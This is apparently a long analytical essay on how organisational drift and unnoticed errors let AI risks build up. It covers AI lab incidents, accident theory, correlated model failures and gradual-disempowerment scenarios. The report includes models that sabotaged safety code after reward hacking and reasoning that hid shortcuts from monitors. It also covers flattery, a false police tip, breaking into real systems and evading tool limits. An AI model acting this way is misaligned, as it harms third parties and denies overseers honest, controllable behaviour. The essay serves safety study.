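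The 24-hour review missed the worst of this behaviour partly because it was rare. If a model does something once in 100,000 sessions, testers need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small team is unlikely to run that many in a day, but ordinary use across a company eventually adds up to that number. The worst incidents also tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated tests imitated poorly. An error in training may also have affected how the model used its written reasoning, which made that reasoning less certain evidence of what the model was doing.

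By Anthropic's measures, even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. The risk still rose because they were more capable and staff gave them harder tasks and more access while checking on them less often. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire her for harder climbs. Nobody at the company needed to approve this extra risk. It is reasonable for an engineer to stop checking a model that is nearly always right, but hundreds of small choices like this can leave a model running with hardly any supervision.

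Anthropic still made an identifiable decision to start using the model internally. It had authority over the model, considered whether the model might damage the company's systems, and went ahead after underestimating the risk. The review was a sensible precaution, and Anthropic says it will repeat it with better tests. Anthropic might have learned more by giving the model to a few dozen engineers for a week, with every session monitored, before opening it to everyone else.

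### Narrow training, broad changes

Training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training never touched. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI, but when the researchers asked the model open questions about other subjects, it sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original model. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

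Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure examples to use in a security class. That model didn't start giving harmful answers, so the code wasn't enough by itself to cause them. The first model seems to have learned something more general from the examples, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that deceives people who trust it. The harmful teacher in the subliminal learning experiments was a model of this sort.

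Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and in up to 40% of answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect to a pattern inside the model associated with villainous characters. They found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

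All of these researchers deliberately used harmful training data, which a company would normally try to avoid. An Anthropic team led by Monte MacDiarmid came closer to commercial practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The team told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats earned full marks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations. In 12% of attempts, it sabotaged code for a safety research project it was supposed to help with. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

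MacDiarmid and colleagues' result means that a flawed reward function can do damage beyond the tasks it was written for. A company that writes a careless test for programming tasks makes a choice about programming, but may end up with a model that is less honest about other things. The AI company in the furniture shop example made the same kind of choice when it rewarded friendliness without thinking about refunds.

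Before 2025 it would have been hard to blame a company for missing this. Turner and colleagues mention a survey, taken before Betley's results came out, in which experts found such an outcome highly unexpected. A software firm that fine-tunes a model on old customer-service replies, some of them misleading, can now check the finished model with a few hundred questions unrelated to customer service. If its managers know about the research and skip the check to save a day, they have decided not to look. At a small firm where nobody has heard of the research, the team will probably test only the answers about refunds.

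## Why do small errors and exceptions go uncorrected inside organisations?

A team that skips a check to save a day usually gets away with it, and so has less reason to do the check next time. Organisations can also leave an error in place after detecting it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Accident researchers have been trying to explain lapses like this since the 1980s, mostly by studying power stations, spacecraft and ships.

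### Small failures that combine

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow started from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979, in which four small failures coincided. A false signal stopped the pumps that fed the cooling system. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut after maintenance, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. A relief valve opened, as it should, and then stuck open. Its light wrongly suggested that it had closed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators trusted their instruments and later cut back the emergency cooling water.

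Perrow argued that systems with two properties will sooner or later have what he called "normal accidents", which follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but so loosely coupled that a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would help much, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

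On this account, the decision is missing because nobody can weigh a combination that nobody has imagined. AI training is complex in Perrow's sense, but it is less clear that it is tightly coupled. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model had begun to address notes to a nonexistent reviewer and pile up caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training. The operators at Three Mile Island could not return their reactor to an earlier state in this way. A hosted model becomes more tightly coupled once millions of people use it, because an update can reach all of them before anyone has looked at the results.

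### How a warning sign becomes normal

Perrow's theory fits accidents that surprise everyone. It explains much less about accidents caused by faults that engineers had known about for years, such as the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which killed its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated how much erosion a ring could survive and concluded that the damage was well within that limit. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers again found reasons to accept it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something that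 was a sign of danger by its own earlier standards.

In Vaughan's account, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol followed their rules, held formal reviews and wrote down their reasons. She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. But at each review, the reviewers compared new damage with the damage that earlier reviews had accepted, so the standard moved a little at a time and nobody at any meeting considered the full change.

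The shuttle's record of 24 flights without losing a crew was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every launch had had a 4% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96²⁴). Even with a 10% chance of disaster, it would have been about 8%.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. People with authority discussed this risk and decided to go ahead, but nobody had decided on the standard they applied that evening, under which some damage to the seals was acceptable and an engineer needed firm data to object.

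### Drift under pressure

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation can't pay its bills; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. Both changes tend to move work towards the third boundary. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where that boundary is until they have crossed it.

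Backup safeguards can speed this up, because someone who drops one precaution sees no effect while the others hold. One of Rasmussen's cases was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them also had to be on the bridge at sailing time, and the captain assumed the doors were shut unless told otherwise. Each habit worked as long as everyone else did their part.

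Suppose a software team drops a nightly check that catches a serious fault on one night in 500. The team has an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of getting through the next 100 nights without such a fault. If it does, it will seem to have good evidence that the check was a waste of time.

People make many choices during this kind of drift, but the choices are about cost and effort, as in Kahn's tyranny of small decisions. Rasmussen preferred to make the safety boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise getting back to safety. He didn't think more rules would stop the drift.

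### Hindsight, and organisations that stay reliable

These accounts mostly work backwards from disasters, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Fischhoff told others that the British had won and asked them how likely each outcome had been, given the same description. They put the chance of a British victory at about 57%.

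It is much easier to pick the right comparison when one already knows what went wrong, and the Challenger accident is a good example. The night before the launch, managers compared only the flights that had O-ring damage, and among those the temperature made no obvious difference. They also had the data on the undamaged flights. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident included those flights, the danger was hard to miss: O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

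Drift is also easy to find, because nearly every organisation, including many that never have a serious accident, skips some checks and uses old workarounds. To show that these shortcuts caused an accident, an investigator would need to know how often similar organisations take them safely. A narrower problem with Perrow's theory is that few disasters fit it. Perrow himself didn't count Challenger as a normal accident, because a known fault in one component had caused it.

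In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began observing organisations that hadn't failed: US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Perrow had argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, that tightly coupled systems need everybody to follow a fixed procedure, and that no organisation can do both. The carriers seemed to do both. Crews followed strict rank in quiet periods, but at busy times authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

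Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of how the US military handled nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses that supported Perrow better than his critics. The organisations the Berkeley group studied also had generous budgets and technology that their staff understood well. AI companies can often match the budgets, but they change their systems much faster and understand them less. Still, the carriers are good evidence that organisations can resist the tendency to drift. Only the details of a case can show whether a particular organisation did, and whether anyone decided anything.

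### Reward code that could see the reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. If the reward function scores this text as well as the result, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the text weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward function's input.

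Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it lasted through the training of three models. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

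Anthropic later traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training tasks, and found other problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time". By spring 2026, it says, its staff were producing new tasks faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge every flagged task, and faults were appearing faster than people could fix them.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes an earlier, separate error of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). That error, in Opus 4.6, exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. With the older Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this at all. In what it calls wild speculation about the cause, Redwood suggests that many groups were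 probably building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was directly responsible for making sure all of them avoided the mistake.

Redwood Research thinks that someone who looked at 100 random samples of the exact text the reward code received would probably have found the error. If 8% of the samples contained reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the earlier error, even if the error affected the full 0.01% of samples. A 95% chance would have required checking about 30,000 samples. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in the earlier models with a few hours of work. Building a process to catch such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

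Redwood Research had the benefit of hindsight, because it chose its check after learning what the error was. The exposed reasoning was one of many things that could have gone wrong, and checking for all of them would take far more than a few hours. But Anthropic already knew what to look for from the small error in Opus 4.6, so the hindsight objection is weaker than usual. Redwood Research also says that the incidents don't represent Anthropic's safety work in general, because the company wasn't relying much on the chain of thought in its case that the model was safe. That may be why the check got little attention.

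To fix the errors, in April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the software around them, so that tasks and rewards now have to meet an agreed specification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks because they were broken or a model could cheat on them, and it put each back into use only after repairing it. Anthropic wrote that the errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

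Nobody seems to have decided to expose the reasoning, which the company was trying to protect. The nearest thing to a decision was to keep adding tasks when the checks couldn't keep up. Staff evidently knew about the backlog, because they were building tools to deal with it. If a manager with authority over the work knew that unchecked tasks often had serious faults and let production continue, that was an identifiable decision about faults in general, though probably not about this one. The reviewers who dismissed warnings also made choices, but they thought the warnings were false alarms. Rasmussen's account fits this fairly well, because there was pressure to produce more and nothing visibly went wrong when the checking fell behind.

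### A misplaced penalty at Google

Google made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main ones.

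During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the error caused the change.

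Anyone monitoring the first run by counting those words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by about a quarter. People usually correct a training error because they notice its effects. This error removed much of what they would have noticed, so good results were no reason to think the run was sound. As at Anthropic, the missing check was to look, before the run began, at exactly what text the scoring code could read.

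The error appears to have lasted for the whole run. Google fixed it by removing the access, and now cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. We can't tell from these figures who set up the penalty or whether anyone reviewed it, but it is hard to call such an accident a decision to accept the risk. The error also did little harm. A small run outside any product is a good place to make such a mistake, if somebody studies it afterwards, as Google did.

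### An update that testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Unlike the Anthropic and Google accounts, it also describes the company's decision to release the update.

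The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using customers' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to press thumbs-up for answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow described. The furniture shop's assistant became too agreeable for a similar reason.

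The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their doubts against the favourable results and released the update on 25 April, a decision it later called wrong. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

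The people who approved this release did make a decision, since they had the authority to stop it, knew that testers were uneasy, and went ahead. They considered the risk by the looser standard, which requires only knowing that something serious might be wrong, but not by the strictest definition, because they didn't know that the problem was flattery. Vaughan described a similar pattern at Thiokol, where engineers who couldn't back their unease with enough data lost the argument.

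How bad the decision was depends partly on how often testers raise such doubts. If they call one update in three slightly off and nearly all of those turn out fine, a vague doubt carries little information, and a company that held back every doubted update would release very little. If they rarely raise doubts, OpenAI should have waited. Afterwards the company promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each release, and to let concerns about personality or deception block a release even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery and an early trial stage for volunteers.

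### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website that collects information from the public. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that the company didn't find out for more than two months. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

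Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such actions into four groups. Claude used basic software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

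Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report, explains that in the detailed examples Claude was doing tasks such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms. None of the examples came from a hacking exercise. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it usually looked for a way round the obstacle instead of stopping. For example, when a practice form wouldn't open, it went to the real one.

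The live internet connection followed standard industry practice. Some tests require a model to find obscure information on the web, which is hard to imitate offline, so AI companies normally run them on the real internet. A company that wants to compare its scores with others' has to do the same. Park adds that Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times to get a reliable average. If a model misused a real website in one attempt out of 10,000, a company that ran 100 tasks 1,000 times each should expect about ten such incidents.

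Anthropic's checks were also badly suited to finding them. The company had improved its monitoring of the AI agents its staff used, but by its own account it had overlooked evaluations. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. If the sample were 5%, any single bad attempt would have a 95% chance of going unreviewed. Sampling works well for finding an error that affects 8% of training episodes, but it would probably miss a single false police tip.

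Anthropic began a more thorough search only after another company's accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says this prompted the company to review its own hacking tests, and the review found three cases of Claude getting into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online.

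The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further case as serious as these four. By then it was also looking for milder incidents, and this wider review uncovered most of the cases in the October report.

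*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded in October by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access is to stay off until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures work. Until then, it will be harder to compare its models with others on tests that need the web. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what a model may do would have prevented some of the failures. But customers give models vague instructions every day, so the company also relies on training and filters.

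Somebody at Anthropic chose to run these tests online, but because the whole industry did so, little prompted anyone to consider the danger. Quite possibly nobody had considered it by 18 July. By the end of the month the company knew that its models could damage real systems during tests. It paused its hacking evaluations and restarted them with stronger safeguards, but it left other kinds of test online until October. Someone must at least have had the chance to weigh that risk by then, so keeping tests online in the later months looks much more like a decision than it does in the earlier ones.

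### When AI doubles the work to review

Review fell behind production in Anthropic's training tasks, and one might expect the same wherever AI speeds up the work. Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with AI, and they make twice as many code changes while the share later reversed stays the same. By this measure, quality would have held up, although Rasmussen would have expected such pressure to push the work towards its safety boundary.

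But if a company makes twice as many code changes and reverses the same share of them, it still reverses about twice as many. Developers also often repair a bad change with another change instead of reversing it, and those repairs wouldn't count as reversals. The larger problem is that people reverse only the errors they notice. Code that breaks something is easy to notice, so a steady share would suggest that developers were still catching those faults. The training errors at Anthropic and Google broke nothing. A company could make more errors like these every month without any change in its share of reversals.

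## Could risks of this kind add up to a catastrophe?

None of the AI failures so far was a catastrophe. A chatbot praised Hitler, strangers could read other people's databases, and training errors made some models harder to monitor. The companies repaired most of the damage once they noticed it. Several researchers argue that ordinary faults and choices could still lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or an irreversible collapse, without a rogue superintelligence or anyone deciding to run the risk.

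### Many disruptions, then a shock

Most writing on existential risk from AI imagines a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock tips it into collapse. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

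1. AI causes many disruptions that are serious but not existential, such as cyberattacks, job losses and floods of false information.
2. These make one another worse, because the economy, politics and the military depend on each other.
3. Together they wear down society's ability to recover.
4. Once that ability is low enough, a modest shock sets off failures that spread around the world and that nobody can reverse.

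She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can no longer tell real news from fake. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

In this scenario, somebody launches the cyberattack on purpose, but nobody decided on the weakness that lets a blackout become a collapse. Kasirzadeh likens the build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. But unlike the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, a society's loss of resilience has no agreed measure.

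### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, created the technology, the harm belongs to the first of six types, "diffusion of responsibility". The other five types involve technology with an identifiable creator, and range from products with a larger effect than anyone expected to weapons built by states. The paper's real-world example of diffusion is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage.

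In one fictional example, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers hand over most of their jobs to it. Automated companies can deal most quickly with other automated companies, and those that insist on human staff go out of business. For years almost everyone benefits, because goods are cheap and people who lose their jobs get generous payments. Eventually the automated companies supply one another with everything they need, forming a "production web" that can run without human workers or customers. The web starts to use up farmland and drinking water, but by then people depend on it for their basic needs and can't easily shut it down.

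Each manager in the story decides to automate one company, and none decides to create the web, much as Kahn's travellers never decided to close their railway. The story's last step, in which the web becomes impossible to stop, is its weakest, because the companies still have boards and governments above them, and both would have to fail for a long time. Critch and Russell point to a precedent for stopping this kind of harm. Small amounts of lead in food can damage people's mental health over time, though nobody notices it in any one meal, and regulators now test for such dangers.

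### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70% of output. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

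If AI does most of the work, institutions need people less, and people lose the influence that came with being needed. Organisations that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. The same thing happens in culture, as AI produces more of what people read and watch, and in the state, as it takes over administration and policing. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits. In the mild version, people stay rich but have less and less say, while in the extreme version they can't even secure food and land.

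The closest real comparison is with "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become more independent of people they don't need. This doesn't always happen, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it had been one before. Oil states also still need human police and officials, so we can't tell from them what would happen in a state that needed nobody.

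People may lose influence well before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such a team wins business with work that no longer reflects its human members' values, the humans have lost some influence, even if one of them still signs every document.

### When everyone relies on the same model

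A society can cope more easily with 100 failures spread over a century than with 100 on the same day. Sharing one point of failure leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes them happen together, as with the assistant's 200 components. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If they instead all fail whenever one shared model does, the chance that all 100 fail together is 1%.

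Researchers call heavy reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than if they had all used independent, less consistent judges.

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random picks among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options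 per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement may have a harmless explanation. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models, answering independently, each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each scores 50% overall, but they are right or wrong together 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), rather than the 50% expected from their scores alone, because both tend to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

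Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed Kim and colleagues' data and allowed for difficulty in this way. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a shared blind spot can look like a hard question. When they included only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, those models seemed almost unrelated. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. They concluded that they couldn't yet tell which explanation was right.

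The models fail together under either explanation, so both are equally bad for an organisation worried about everything failing at once. But the choice of remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a question is hard for every model, switching suppliers won't help, but a human expert might. If the models share a blind spot, a model trained very differently might also help.

A shared tendency can also be useful. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured what was left of each model's behaviour after accounting for its response to mispriced shares. More capable models resembled each other more in this remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between models, the variance of the average over N models is

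(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks only the first term. The researchers put σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Averaging ten models would therefore reduce the variance from 0.021 to about 0.011, and averaging 100 would reduce it only to about 0.010. If the 100 models were independent, the variance would be about 0.0002.

When Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, because the models detected mispricing and traded to correct it. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. This time, the gap between price and value grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline. However, the commentary told the models to trade on the lower estimate,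 and each market contained only one kind of model and no human traders who might have doubted the commentary. A real market would have more variety, but false information that many models acted on could still do damage.

Shared weaknesses are a particular problem when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software that AI writes, protects and tests. If each stage independently misses 10% of flaws, 0.1% get past all three, but if all three stages use the same model and miss the same flaws, 10% do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers can overstate a system's diversity, so an organisation that buys its three tools from three companies may still overestimate its protection.

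Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They focus mainly on decisions about individuals, such as hiring, and doubt that a shared algorithm makes the same applicant more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their conclusion is a useful response to the critics, but it doesn't settle what happens when hospitals and banks rely on a model that fails for all of them at once.

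### Only slightly riskier than the last one

AI developers often assess a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without any assessment showing it.

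Suppose five developers each release two models a year, and every new model is 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After three years and 30 releases, the newest model is 1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3 times as risky as the one they started from. Each developer has truthfully reported an increase of 5%, but only by comparing its model with the riskiest one available rather than with the starting point. Engineers made the same mistake before the Challenger accident when they kept comparing O-ring damage with the damage on earlier shuttle flights.

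A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but measuring each developer's marginal risk can still miss the risk that developers create together. Suppose there are five equally capable models, and the chance of an attack is 10% as long as an attacker can use at least one of them. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance is still 10%, so each developer can correctly say that its own marginal risk is zero. Yet if all five withdrew their models, the chance of an attack would fall to zero.

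A company deciding alone whether to release a model still has good reason to ask about marginal risk. If criminals can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, holding this one back may protect nobody and deprive others of its benefits. But the answer doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable. Each developer decides only whether to accept its own 5%, so none of them decides on the resulting fourfold increase.

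Older industries often limit total risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. European transport rules instead require a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. That rule wouldn't limit total risk if the number of systems kept growing.

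### Does society repair the damage in time?

Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people repair it. Suppose AI does 4 units of damage to a society's institutions every year, and people repair a share of the existing damage. That share is 50% minus one percentage point for each unit of damage, because a damaged society is worse at repairs. At 10 units, people repair 40%, or 4 units, so the damage stays at 10. At 40 units, they repair only 10%, which is also 4 units. If a shock raises the damage to 39, it slowly falls back to 10. If a shock raises it to 41, it grows every year. A society at 10 units can therefore recover from any shock smaller than 30 units.

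If AI does 6 units of damage a year instead of 4, the damage settles at 20 and the tipping point falls to 30, so a shock of just over 10 is enough to cause a collapse. Above 6.25 units a year, the damage keeps growing even without a shock. The increase would be easy to overlook, because life at 20 units might not seem very different from life at 10.

The accumulative hypothesis needs something like the assumption that damage weakens society's ability to repair it. If people always repaired half of the existing damage each year, damage added at 6 units a year would level off at 12 units, and society would eventually recover from any shock. Damage might even strengthen repair, since accidents often prompt people to act. Supabase closed its default after researchers had found exposed databases, and Anthropic froze its training tasks for a month after finding errors, though both fixes came long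 after the faults began.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

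Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow this process, such as people forming unions, striking and voting. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded protection from AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

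This is a serious gap, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička admits that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect countries that hold back to lose ground to those that don't, and AI-run security forces to make protest less effective. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict. Nobody knows how well society would repair this sort of damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience against AI as uneven and largely untested.

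### Would people notice and stop it?

The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that a slow loss of influence gives people time to respond, which a sudden takeover may not. It also questions whether everyone would lose influence. When wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are people. Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the money. The likely result would be a small, very powerful elite, which is dangerous in a different way. The post argues that this elite would usually lose control too only if AI were misaligned. If AI were aligned, a few dozen leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading and agree to stop.

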